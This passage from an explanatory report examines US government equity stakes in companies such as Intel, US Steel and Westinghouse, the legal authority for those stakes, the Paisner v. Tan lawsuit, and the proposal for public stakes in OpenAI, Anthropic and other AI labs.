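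| D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum | Quantum computers | Up to $100 million each | Shares worth $100 million from each | Final awards, September 2026; shares issued |

A non-controlling stake can still carry votes. A 5% holder can't normally control a company, but its votes might matter in a close contest. The department's next letters of intent, signed with four companies on 22 October, specified that its stakes would be both non-controlling and non-voting. If that becomes standard, the smaller companies will avoid the problem that Intel's shareholders face, where the government's votes help protect the existing board.

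The October letters also show how broadly the department interprets chip research. Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which are trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, could receive $260 million of the $389 million. According to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026), the four companies' research covers power semiconductors, modules and materials. In August, GAO complained that the department had not explained how its new awards would serve the research programmes Congress had ordered, though it did not examine the October deals.

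None of these companies builds leading general-purpose AI models. NIST's call excludes general uses of AI that have no direct connection to chip research, so this programme offers no obvious way to buy a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Control, later value and revenue

The government has also made deals that separate profit from control, or that have nothing to do with ownership.

The government's golden share in US Steel consists almost entirely of control rights, and it can affect the company's decisions without a formal veto. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick had told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan. An ordinary shareholder with 10% of the votes would have had trouble getting the same result so quickly.

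The agreement with Westinghouse, which designs nuclear reactors, mostly gives the government a claim on the company's future value. The government can force Westinghouse to list its shares on a stock exchange if the company is worth more than $30 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* describes the accompanying right as a five-year option to buy 20% of the company at a $17.5 billion discount.

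The terms that Westinghouse's owners announced in October 2025 give the government 20% of the company's value above $17.5 billion. The government's share would be worth $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30 billion and nothing at $17.5 billion. The government therefore risks little on the company's present value, but its claim takes effect only after it arranges at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors.

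The power to force a listing matters because a stake in a private company can be hard to sell. A listing gives the shares a public price and makes them easier to sell. The Intel agreement needed no such power because Intel was already listed.

The government sought only a share of revenue from Nvidia and AMD. In August 2025 Trump confirmed an arrangement in which the government would license exports of certain AI chips to China and the companies would give it 15% of their revenue from those sales. The arrangement covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, both weaker than the companies' best chips. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15% but had not published any regulation requiring it. At that point Nvidia did not treat the payment as a settled legal obligation.

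In December 2025 Trump raised the figure to 25% when he said that Nvidia could sell its stronger H200 chip to approved customers in China. In January 2026 the administration turned this share into a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, with exemptions for most American uses. The tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China, because the export rules require these Taiwanese-made chips to pass through the United States for testing. The government therefore collects an import duty instead of a percentage of an export sale, which matters because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

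The companies owe the charge on every qualifying chip, even if they make little profit on the sale. Unlike an equity stake, though, it doesn't dilute their shareholders or affect their business outside China. The government collects the 25% only if it grants licences and China lets its companies buy the chips.

### How many stakes are there?

No agency publishes an official list of the stakes, so the available totals come from journalists and research institutes that follow announcements. A Treasury spokesperson told Fortune in July 2026 that agencies report equity "in different ways". That month Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, called the stakes "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

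| Who counted | When in 2026 | Number | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | Early July | 30 | $26.7 billion |
| Fortune | July | 30 | Not given here |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 30 July | 39 | $27.7 billion |
| Cato Institute | Late October | 40 | Not given here |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Late October | 43 | About $30 billion |

Much of the difference is timing. Between the two July versions of the Council on Foreign Relations tracker, the number of deals rose by nine, or almost a third, but their total value rose by only $1 billion, or less than 4%. The number involving the Commerce Department rose from 17 to 24, which matches the seven letters of intent the department signed on 29 July. Those letters were worth $874 million, so they explain most of the added value too.

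The definitions also differ. The Council on Foreign Relations includes what it calls quasi-equity, and its tracker covers warrants and the US Steel golden share. The Wall Street Journal's total of 43 in late October, as relayed by 金融界, covers deals for shares or warrants. It includes deals outside the technology sector, one of which gives the government 35% of a company competing for oil business in Venezuela.

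Ehsan attributes the gap between the Council on Foreign Relations' count of 43 and the Cato Institute's 40 to deals by the Development Finance Corporation, which only the Council counts. Those deals can't fully explain the gap, because the Council had already listed six of them in July, and removing six from 43 leaves 37. The lists must differ in other ways, perhaps in how they treat companies with more than one deal, such as GlobalFoundries, which was part of the May, July and October announcements.

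The count of government stakes depends most on whether it includes letters of intent. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* covers every announced deal to acquire equity, and Cato policy analyst Tad DeHaven described the 40 as announced or completed. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, used a similar figure to state that Washington "now owns equity stakes in 40 companies", which is probably too high. There were fifteen letters of intent: four with quantum companies that had no final awards in September, seven from July and four from October. Unless many of these had become final by late October, more than a third of the 40 deals were still not final then.

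The $30 billion total includes planned awards, such as IBM's $1 billion, and money in completed deals that still depends on milestones, so it is neither what the government has spent nor what its holdings are worth. Intel's $8.9 billion makes up almost 30% of the total, so changes in Intel's share price can outweigh everything that happens at the smaller companies.

Counting the stakes the government actually holds would require checking each company. Listed companies such as D-Wave have to tell investors when they issue a large number of shares. SandboxAQ, xLight and Extropic are private, so the public mostly depends on what they and the Commerce Department choose to announce.

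## What law lets the executive take shares

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it and can spend money only on the purposes Congress chose. To take shares, an agency therefore needs a law that lets it acquire them and, if it is paying, funds that Congress allows it to spend on them. A few agencies clearly have both. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon have relied on laws that authorize other kinds of support for industry, and lawyers disagree about whether those laws also let the government own shares.

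| Route | Who can use it | What the money is for | Does the law provide for shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development finance law of 2018 | Development Finance Corporation | Projects mainly in poorer countries | Yes, for minority stakes |
| Small business investment law | Small Business Administration | Small companies, through private funds | Yes |
| CHIPS Act factory money | Commerce Department | Chip plants and equipment in the United States | Not explicitly |
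| CHIPS Act research money | Commerce Department | Research, prototypes and start-ups | Partly: it provides for an investment fund |
| Defense Production Act, section 303 | The president | Essential defence supplies that industry won't provide in time | Not explicitly |
| Industrial Base Fund | Defense Department | Defence suppliers | Not explicitly |

### Agencies that can clearly buy shares

Few federal agencies have undisputed legal authority to take shares in companies. Taylor-Kale (2026), who ran industrial base policy at the Pentagon from 2023 to 2025, names the Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*.

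The law that created the Development Finance Corporation lets it buy shares "as a minority investor". As Congress passed it in 2018, the law also limited the corporation to 30% of the equity in any one project and directed it towards poorer countries. The power is clear, but it is poorly suited to investing in a chipmaker or an AI company in California.

The Small Business Administration licenses and helps finance private funds, whose managers choose the companies. Taylor-Kale also mentions In-Q-Tel, a venture firm that the CIA started with support from Congress. It invests in young companies whose technology is useful for intelligence and national security.

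Congress has also granted temporary powers to take equity during emergencies. The 2008 bank rescue law generally required the Treasury to get warrants from listed companies whose troubled assets it bought. The 2020 pandemic law provided for warrants or shares from airlines that borrowed from the Treasury, and barred the Treasury from voting any common stock it acquired. These laws show that Congress can grant this power explicitly, which makes it harder for an administration to argue that general language grants it too.

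### Factory grants and research awards under the CHIPS Act

Congress provided the factory money "to incentivize investment in facilities and equipment in the United States". The programme offers grants, loans and loan guarantees, and its provisions don't mention shares. Commerce's best argument rests on a more general section of the act, which lets the secretary enter into contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions" on "such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate".

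An "other transaction" is a flexible agreement outside the usual rules for federal contracts and grants. According to Consilium Law, the Commerce Department interprets the term as covering equity investments. Senator Todd Young, who steered the CHIPS Act through Congress, told reporters he knew of nobody who had considered equity stakes when drafting it. Peter Harrell made a similar point to PBS and urged the administration to explain its legal reasoning. Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America’s new industrial equity deals* notes that the government did not state a legal basis for renegotiating Intel's awards.

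The general section is broad enough to make this a serious argument. It also lets the department require payments from a company as a condition of support, which seems to cover something like the cash-flow share in Intel's 2024 agreement. But a share of one project's cash flow is much less than a permanent voting stake in the whole company. In 2022 Bernie Sanders proposed an amendment that would have required chip companies to give the government warrants or shares in return for grants, and Congress didn't adopt it. That counts a little against Commerce, though Congress could have declined to require stakes without meaning to forbid them.

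The Government Corporation Control Act bars an agency from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless Congress has specifically authorised it. The Act probably doesn't apply to the Intel stake, because Intel doesn't act for the government and a 10% stake doesn't make it a government corporation.

The Intel deal also dropped the milestones that the company had to reach before it got paid, and Washington Monthly (2025) argues that the government had no legal authority to do this. The act requires the Commerce secretary to set target dates for major projects and to recover money when a company misses them, with some room for waivers. Commerce could answer that the detailed milestones were terms of a contract, which the two sides were free to amend. Even if a court accepted that Commerce can own shares, it might still find that the department paid Intel too early.

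Commerce has a stronger legal case for the stakes it bought with research money, in companies such as xLight and SandboxAQ. The CHIPS Act calls for a national semiconductor technology centre, and one of the centre's functions is to "establish and capitalize an investment fund" that supports start-ups. Such a fund would normally buy shares.

However, Congress gave that job to the centre and wanted the fund set up in partnership with the private sector. Commerce has since cut off Natcast, which was supposed to run the centre, and now chooses companies itself. The law therefore gives clearer support for spending the research money on shares than for letting officials pick the companies. The money must also go to semiconductor research, which may be harder to show for a fusion company than for a maker of chip lasers.

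### The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's fund

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and is the government's main peacetime tool for expanding defence industries. The Pentagon hasn't clearly said which law supports its stakes in minerals and missile companies. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) reconstructs the likely arguments and concludes that the stakes are probably unlawful.

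Section 303 of the act lets the president "make provision" for buying "an industrial resource or a critical technology item", and for "the development of production capabilities". Press describes two ways to read this as allowing the government to buy shares. In the first, an industrial resource is defined to include services, which include any effort incidental to producing defence goods. Raising capital is arguably such an effort, so a government that buys a company's new shares is buying a service from it. The second, more direct reading treats an equity investment as a way of providing for production capabilities.

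The argument from definitions is a stretch, because an investor who buys shares isn't normally the company's customer. The direct argument is better, though Press objects that in 1951 the phrase "make provision" appeared under a heading about purchases of raw materials, which suggests that Congress was thinking of supply contracts. He adds that another part of the original act let the government requisition property, which would have been largely unnecessary if section 303 already covered acquiring interests in companies. This second objection seems weaker, because requisition takes property from an unwilling owner, while a share purchase needs the company's agreement. Congress could have had reasons to provide for both.

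The procedural conditions may be a bigger obstacle. The president must personally find that the country is short of something essential to its defence, that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the chosen action is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical remedy. He must notify Congress in writing, and Congress must authorise in advance any spending above $50 million, a threshold that every Pentagon equity purchase exceeded. The president can waive these requirements to avert a shortage, but Press found no notice to Congress and no disclosed waiver.

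The Pentagon has also pointed to its Industrial Base Fund. In 2025 Congress gave the fund more than $8 billion, including $5 billion for "investments in critical minerals supply chains". The Pentagon could argue that "investments" ordinarily include buying shares. But in December 2025 Congress listed the forms that payments from the fund may take, and equity wasn't on the list. Press allows that the Pentagon's own power to make "other transactions" might still provide a basis for buying shares, but the meaning of that phrase is also in dispute at Commerce.

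Before the Pentagon's first deals, the White House budget office asked Congress to authorize the department to take equity stakes. Congress didn't add that power to the annual defence bill. The request makes it harder to argue that older laws clearly allowed the stakes, though an administration can ask for clearer authority without conceding that it has none.

The Energy Department can cite a longer record, because it takes warrants alongside its loans and did so with Tesla in 2010. A warrant that compensates the lender for risk is easier to defend, as a term of the loan, than shares taken in return for a grant.

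### *Paisner v. Tan*

Richard Paisner's lawsuit over the Intel stake could give a court its first chance to decide whether the CHIPS Act allows such deals. The complaint makes four claims, and Paisner doesn't need to win all of them. He can ask the court to cancel the stake as illegal even if Intel's directors behaved well, and he can still argue that they breached their duties to the company if the court finds the stake legal.

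Paisner argues that no law authorised the stake, because only Congress can make the government part-owner of a listed company and it has not done so in the CHIPS Act or anywhere else. If that is right, the contract is void. The Justice Department, which is defending Commerce, replies that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to a Daily Journal report relayed in TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). "Expressly" looks too strong if the department is relying on the clause about other transactions. That clause gives Commerce wide freedom over terms but leaves the court to decide whether those terms can include ownership.

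Intel warned investors in August 2025 that a branch of government could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". It added that the agreement bound only the Commerce Department, and that no other agency had promised not to challenge it. Paisner treats this warning, together with the lack of a legal opinion certifying the deal, as a sign that Intel's directors couldn't vouch for its legality. The warning shows that Intel regarded the deal's legality as an open question, but it isn't an admission that the deal was illegal, because companies write such warnings to protect themselves.

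**The government gave only what it already owed.** In contract law, a promise to do what you already have to do generally doesn't count as payment for something new. Paisner applies this rule to both blocks of shares. *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (Dorf on Law, 2025) makes the related argument that Congress cancelled some Biden-era spending but left the CHIPS Act money alone, and that a grant belongs to its recipient. This holds for money Intel had already received, but Intel gave up the shares for money Commerce hadn't yet paid.

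Intel's lawyers argue that the board won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Delaware law favours the directors on the claim that they wasted Intel's assets, because Paisner has to show an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would have accepted it. The D&O Diary, which covers directors' legal liability, suggests that a board in Intel's position could also argue that the money paid for investments that benefit every shareholder. Intel got billions of dollars early and with fewer conditions, so waste will be hard to prove even if the price was too low.

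**The board acted under threat.** Paisner's evidence for this has improved. In November 2026 WIRED reported on internal notes and minutes that had been hidden in the public version of his complaint. According to these documents, as relayed in *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because Trump expected to announce a deal on those terms that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but a summary for the directors recorded his warning that rejection "will have consequences" he could not predict. He also suggested the administration's goodwill could help Intel, for instance with customers.

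According to the minutes, the board found the proposed economic terms unattractive "in their current form". The directors approved a deal two days later. That wording is compatible with Intel's account, in which the board bargained and the terms improved.

These papers are strong evidence of pressure on the company. That isn't enough to support Paisner's claim against the directors, because directors who give in to protect the company from retaliation may be doing their job. He alleges that they were protecting themselves, since any of them could have become the target of the president's next post. The published passages are much better evidence that the directors feared for the company than that they feared for themselves, so the passages may hurt the government's side of the case more than the directors'.

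**The voting agreement rewarded the directors.** Paisner argues that the government's promise to vote with the board was a benefit no other shareholder received, and so a breach of the directors' duty of loyalty. Intel's best answer is that the promise keeps the government passive. Shareholders might worry more about a president who could vote 9% of Intel freely than about a board with some extra protection. But non-voting shares would also have kept the government passive, and Paisner alleges that the directors never considered an alternative.

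Paisner asks the court to cancel the shares and the warrant, return the escrowed shares to Intel and award damages. He doesn't propose that Intel return the money, because he thinks the government owed it anyway. Letting Intel keep the money could be the hardest part of the remedy, because if the whole agreement is void, Intel may also lose its release from the 2024 milestones, and Commerce could ask for some of the $5.7 billion back.

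The case began in March 2026 in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in disputes about company directors. On 10 April Commerce moved it to the federal district court in Delaware, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported. Commerce used a law that lets federal officers and agencies transfer certain cases against them out of state courts. On 21 May Intel and its directors asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss the case, and Lutnick and Commerce filed their own motion.

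No court has yet ruled on whether the government's Intel stake is lawful. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), a copy of the docket that runs to 4 June, lists only procedural rulings. Andrews let Intel file its brief under seal and approved an agreement about Paisner's reply. Both motions were still pending in late November, and the court had scheduled a hearing for 10 December.

### The AIG case and who can sue

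In an earlier case, a shareholder persuaded a judge that a government stake was illegal but still got nothing. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, and the government received almost 80% of AIG's equity in return. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the United States for billions of dollars.

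In *Starr International v. United States*, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers in rescuing AIG. The law let the Fed make emergency loans and charge interest, but not demand ownership as a condition of a loan. Wheeler nevertheless awarded no damages, reasoning that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and its shareholders would have lost everything anyway.

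In 2017 an appeals court set aside Wheeler's finding of illegality without deciding whether he was right. It held that the claim over the new shares belonged to AIG, not Starr, and AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018. Paisner can therefore cite Wheeler's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

Paisner has avoided one of Starr's problems by bringing his main claims on Intel's behalf. Only his complaint about diluted voting rights is a direct claim of his own. He therefore has to persuade the court that asking Intel's board to sue would have been pointless because most directors couldn't have judged the request impartially. Eleven of the twelve directors he named were on the board that approved the deal.

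His position on damages is also better than Starr's, because Intel wasn't about to fail. Without the deal, Intel might have kept its grants without giving up shares, or sued Commerce for the money. The government's best reply is that Intel would have missed many of the milestones and never collected the full amount. If so, the AIG reasoning would apply in part, and Intel's loss would be smaller than the value of the shares.

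Most other people can't get a federal court to hear their case, because they must show a concrete injury of their own, and disliking how the government uses tax money is almost never enough. Individual members of Congress usually can't sue over a loss of Congress's power either. The company that receives the money could sue, but it rarely wants to.

Competitors may have the best chance of challenging a stake when the government buys from a company it partly owns. Press gives the example of the Pentagon's $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris, a defence contractor. A rival that loses a contract to that business could file a bid protest, arguing that the Pentagon had a financial interest in the winner and so couldn't judge the bids fairly. No court has considered that argument. It also wouldn't help much in challenging a stake in a company like SandboxAQ, which is private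 and took research money that its owners wanted. Many of the smaller technology stakes have no obvious challenger, whether or not they are legal.

### What Congress has considered

Congress could settle much of this by writing the power into law. It had a chance to do so because the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In July, Taylor-Kale wrote that Congress was considering an update to the act that would formally let the president take stakes. She favours using equity to secure defence supplies, but wants Congress to define when the government can do so and to outlaw conflicts of interest.

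The House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act for five years. According to *DPA Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* (2026), it would bar the government from using the act's resources to buy shares if the purchase took its holding to 15%. The cap could please the administration, because by forbidding large stakes Congress would imply that smaller ones are allowed, which the present act doesn't make clear.

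The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would instead let the Office of Strategic Capital, a Pentagon lending office, take equity stakes, and would ban the use of the Industrial Base Fund for that purpose. It would also limit how much the office can invest and in which fields. Press reports called this progress on 10 September, when the provisions were not yet law.

Taylor-Kale and Press both wrote before the deadline, so they describe what Congress was considering, not what it finally did about the act. A plain renewal would leave the dispute over section 303 unresolved. If the section lapsed, the president couldn't use it for new deals. Neither outcome would settle the Intel case, because Commerce used the CHIPS Act there. Nor would the House cap or the Senate's Pentagon provisions give Commerce a general power to own technology companies.

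Supporters of equity stakes also have reasons to want clearer law. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* supports them as a way to protect taxpayers, but makes "defensible legal authority" the first part of its four-part test. A company that builds a factory with government money needs to know that a court won't undo the deal.

### Could the government accept shares as a gift?

If an AI company donated shares, as in OpenAI's idea of a 5% contribution from each leading lab, the government wouldn't be spending money that Congress had set aside for something else. But an agency generally can't accept a gift for its own use without a law that allows it, because donations could otherwise let it exceed the budget Congress gave it.

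Several laws let parts of the executive accept property. The Commerce secretary can accept it "for the purpose of aiding or facilitating the work of the Department of Commerce", and the Treasury has a similar power for its own work. Shares are property, so either department could try to accept them this way. The gift would have to serve the department's work, however. Commerce could plausibly use a gift to support research on measuring AI systems, but holding shares so that citizens can collect the dividends doesn't look much like the work of either department.

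A law on gifts to reduce the national debt also lets the Treasury accept intangible property, which would include shares, but only on condition that the government sells it and puts the proceeds towards the debt. This is probably the clearest existing authority for taking donated shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, but it doesn't fit well with Trump's description of the public as a partner, because the government couldn't keep the stake.

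Unless a special rule applies, an official "receiving money for the Government from any source" must deposit it in the Treasury. That would normally cover both dividends and the proceeds from selling shares. The Constitution bars anyone from withdrawing the money without an appropriation by Congress. The president may be able to accept some shares under existing law, but he would almost certainly need a new law to send the income to citizens.

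The company's directors also need authority to give shares away. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets companies donate for the public welfare, but its courts have expected gifts to be reasonable in size. A 5% stake in a leading AI lab would be far larger than an ordinary corporate donation. Directors could defend it more easily with shareholders' approval or evidence that the company would benefit.

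That second defence depends on whether the gift is voluntary. The most obvious benefit to a company of giving the government shares is goodwill from the officials who approve its exports, buy its products and write its rules. If officials demand shares in return for a decision they should make on other grounds, the transfer starts to look like a tax, which only Congress can impose. A company can sue to recover property that the government took without legal authority (an "illegal exaction"), but it would be suing its own regulator.

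A signed statement that the gift of shares was voluntary would be weak evidence that it was. Shapiro acknowledged that Intel's board was free to refuse, but in the same conversation warned of consequences if it did. It would be better evidence if a lab declined to give shares and kept getting licences and contracts on the same terms as the labs that gave them.

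## The proposal for stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier AI companies

The idea of public stakes in frontier AI companies seems to have started with OpenAI, though Trump brought it wide attention. Sam Altman had been raising it with the administration for more than a year before Trump discussed it with reporters. Accounts of the private talks come almost entirely from anonymous sources and don't always match Trump's public statements.

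### Altman's pitch

NOTUS broke the story on 4 June 2026 in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Two anonymous people told the news site that Altman had put the idea to Trump in early 2025 and had discussed it periodically with senior officials since. Three people said officials had held preliminary talks with major AI companies about acquiring some of their shares. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and one source said the returns could pay for a dividend to every American household.

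Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the only executive the sources named in the private discussions about shares. The sources cautioned that the legal mechanism was unclear and that the deal might never happen. The White House declined to comment, and OpenAI referred NOTUS to a policy paper it had published in April. In that paper OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", but left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to pay for it.

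Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times soon confirmed it, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Altman was in Washington that week, just after Bernie Sanders had announced his plan for a 50% public stake. He asked to see Sanders, and the two talked for nearly an hour. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports, citing people with knowledge of the conversation, that Altman wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but couldn't support 50%. Sanders's spokesman, Jeremy Slevin, said on the record that Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points. One was that the public should own enough of the companies to have a say in their decisions, which a stake of a few per cent wouldn't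 achieve.

Altman also met Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science and technology, and leaders of both parties in Congress. The leaders included Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, according to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI would not say whether the fund had come up in these meetings.

Altman's proposal may appeal now partly because its timing can make it look like a cheaper alternative to Sanders's, but if NOTUS's sources are right, Altman first pitched it more than a year before Sanders announced his own plan.

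### Trump's partnership and the promised meeting

The day after the NOTUS report, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the public might become a partner with the AI companies. He said he had spoken to "all of them" and had a meeting scheduled very soon "with all of the companies", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Donald Trump on AI companies* (2026). He said executives would probably visit the White House the following week.

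Some of the companies did not know what Trump was referring to. White House officials and people in the industry said that nobody had scheduled such a meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). Four anonymous sources said that certain AI companies had not taken part in the conversations Trump described. One guessed that he had talked to a single executive and called his account "largely an overexaggeration". Trump may well have spoken to every large AI company, but his own statement is the only public evidence that he discussed equity with all of them.

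On 10 June Trump said he would meet "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly" and that he expected them to agree to give something back to the public. *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (Erickson, Hunnicutt and Rozen, 2026) reports that a White House official would not say who was coming. Several industry representatives told Politico that no invitations had gone out as of early that week. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that the meeting still hadn't happened a week later.

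Trump met several of the chief executives on 17 June at a working lunch during the G7 summit in France. Altman, Google's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei attended, along with Meta's Alexandr Wang and the heads of Mistral, Cohere and Salesforce. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) describes the subject as an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House hosted OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August to review a framework for evaluating AI models.

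Neither of these seems to be the meeting Trump promised, and no outlet appears to have reported a meeting about stakes. A former Trump aide told the Washington Examiner that the announcement was an "opening move", and that Trump had often announced things to make them happen. That explanation is plausible, which makes Trump's June statements weak evidence that a negotiation was under way.

### The 5% offer

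On 2 July the Financial Times, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks, reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Altman had discussed the stake with Trump, Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent, according to Reuters' summary, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*. OpenAI's executives wanted every leading American AI company to put 5% of its equity into a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state set up with oil revenue and which pays residents a yearly dividend. It was unclear from the report whether OpenAI's rivals would agree, and Reuters couldn't initially confirm the report.

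Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. The government would pay no cash for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). In the Intel deal, by contrast, the company received $5.7 billion when it issued the first shares. OpenAI's existing owners would bear the whole cost. If OpenAI issued new shares to the fund, an investor with 10% of the company would end up with 9.5%, a loss of about $4.3 billion at the March valuation.

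Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that AI companies are so valuable that the government would have to spend more to get a meaningful stake. That is a good objection to buying shares, but it doesn't apply if the companies give them away.

The Financial Times called the talks "conceptual" and added that the plan might need an act of Congress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, a person familiar with the matter described the conversations as "very preliminary". The Next Web's description of the two sides as edging "closer to a deal" therefore seems too strong. It's also unclear whether OpenAI would go ahead if its rivals refused. If only OpenAI gave shares, its investors would bear a cost that its competitors' investors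 avoided, though it might also be the only company to gain the government's goodwill.

The 5% figure was at the top of the 1% to 5% range that industry supporters of the idea had been considering a month earlier, according to Axios' *Trump*.

### The public case for sharing the gains

Altman and Trump have publicly made much the same argument, that AI may create enormous wealth and most of it will go to a small number of owners unless the public gets a share. Altman considers a financial stake the best way to provide that share. Trump also said Americans are "going to like it better" if they benefit, and five days later predicted that giving something back would make it "very popular".

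Vice President JD Vance prefers shares to taxes because he thinks tax policy alone would struggle to spread the wealth from AI widely enough, according to a second-hand report of a podcast interview in Digital Today, a Korean outlet. He argued that AI companies could create several trillion dollars of value over the next 10 to 20 years. He has also said that Trump prefers equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

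Vance's argument has some merit, because a company that spends everything it earns on growth may pay little tax on its profits for years while its shareholders benefit from a large rise in the value of their shares. But such a company is also unlikely to pay dividends. Rinehart expects no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". Until then, the government would have to sell its shares or borrow against them to raise money.

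Polls provide good evidence that AI is unpopular. In a Quinnipiac poll that NOTUS cited, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. A Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 8 June found that half feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Neither finding is about government stakes in AI companies, so neither is evidence of whether Americans want such stakes or would like AI better if they had them.

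There are reasons to doubt that a dividend would reduce opposition to AI. Cappelletti and Kim describe local opposition to data centres over electricity demand, water use and environmental damage. A dividend might help people pay their electricity bills, but it wouldn't lower them. It might also seem small to someone who had lost a job.

### The motives that others suspect

Several commentators on the proposal think OpenAI wants something other than a fairer distribution of wealth. They have some circumstantial evidence, but most of it is about what OpenAI would gain rather than what Altman intended.

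One suspected motive for the proposal is the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. On 1 June, Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same, according to Rajan and Dey in *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a government stake before a listing could ease investors' worries about American regulation. But he also expected other countries to demand similar stakes in return for access to their markets, and customers in Europe and Asia to question the neutrality of American AI companies.

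Some investors told Axios that the idea looked like a publicity stunt. One, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

Another theory is that OpenAI wants protection against failure. An anonymous source told the Washington Examiner that "it's hard to fail when the government is attached to you". An AI industry source said OpenAI wanted government support so that it wouldn't "go belly up". The Information reported that OpenAI's documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. In 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had talked to the government about loan guarantees for building chip factories, but had not sought them for its data centres.

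The losses and the loan talks make this theory more credible. But the second source doesn't endorse the idea of government stakes and may work for a competitor. A gift of shares also wouldn't bring OpenAI any money. Lichtenberg called a stake in such unprofitable companies "a bailout in a blazer". That description would be fair if the government paid for its shares. If the shares were free, the risk is that the government might later rescue a company to protect the value of its holding.

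OpenAI also had a reason to want friendlier regulators. In late June, it delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6, its newest model, at the administration's request. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced models. The Financial Times report came within days of the GPT-5.6 delay. Altman had first raised the idea in early 2025, so neither restriction prompted it, but they may have made it more attractive.

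Axios described Trump as a dealmaker looking for profit, giving the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. Trump had just told reporters, while talking about Intel, that he "should be a stockbroker". Lichtenberg emphasised pressure from Trump's supporters. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, was attacking AI companies on his show for copyright theft and job losses, and Republican strategists could see this discontent in their polling.

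The former Trump aide who spoke to the Washington Examiner was more blunt about how Trump might get his way, saying the companies had to "play ball or he can just turn off the money". Mueller speculated that the export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards taking equity, but the government lifted them on 30 June, and neither side has announced a transfer of Anthropic shares.

### What the companies have said

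OpenAI is the only frontier AI company known to have offered shares. The others range from uninterested to silent.

| Company | Position on giving the government shares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Has discussed giving 5%, and has proposed that rivals give similar stakes | Anonymous sources; its April paper supports a public wealth fund |
| Anthropic | Not in talks about its own equity as of June and July; supports other ways of sharing the gains | Anonymous sources on the talks; its own policy papers on the alternatives |
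| Google | No public position | Declined to comment |
| Meta | Not a priority | Joel Kaplan, on the record |
| Microsoft | Cool towards the idea | Mueller's description of its executives' reaction |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | No public position | xAI declined to comment; SpaceX did not immediately respond |

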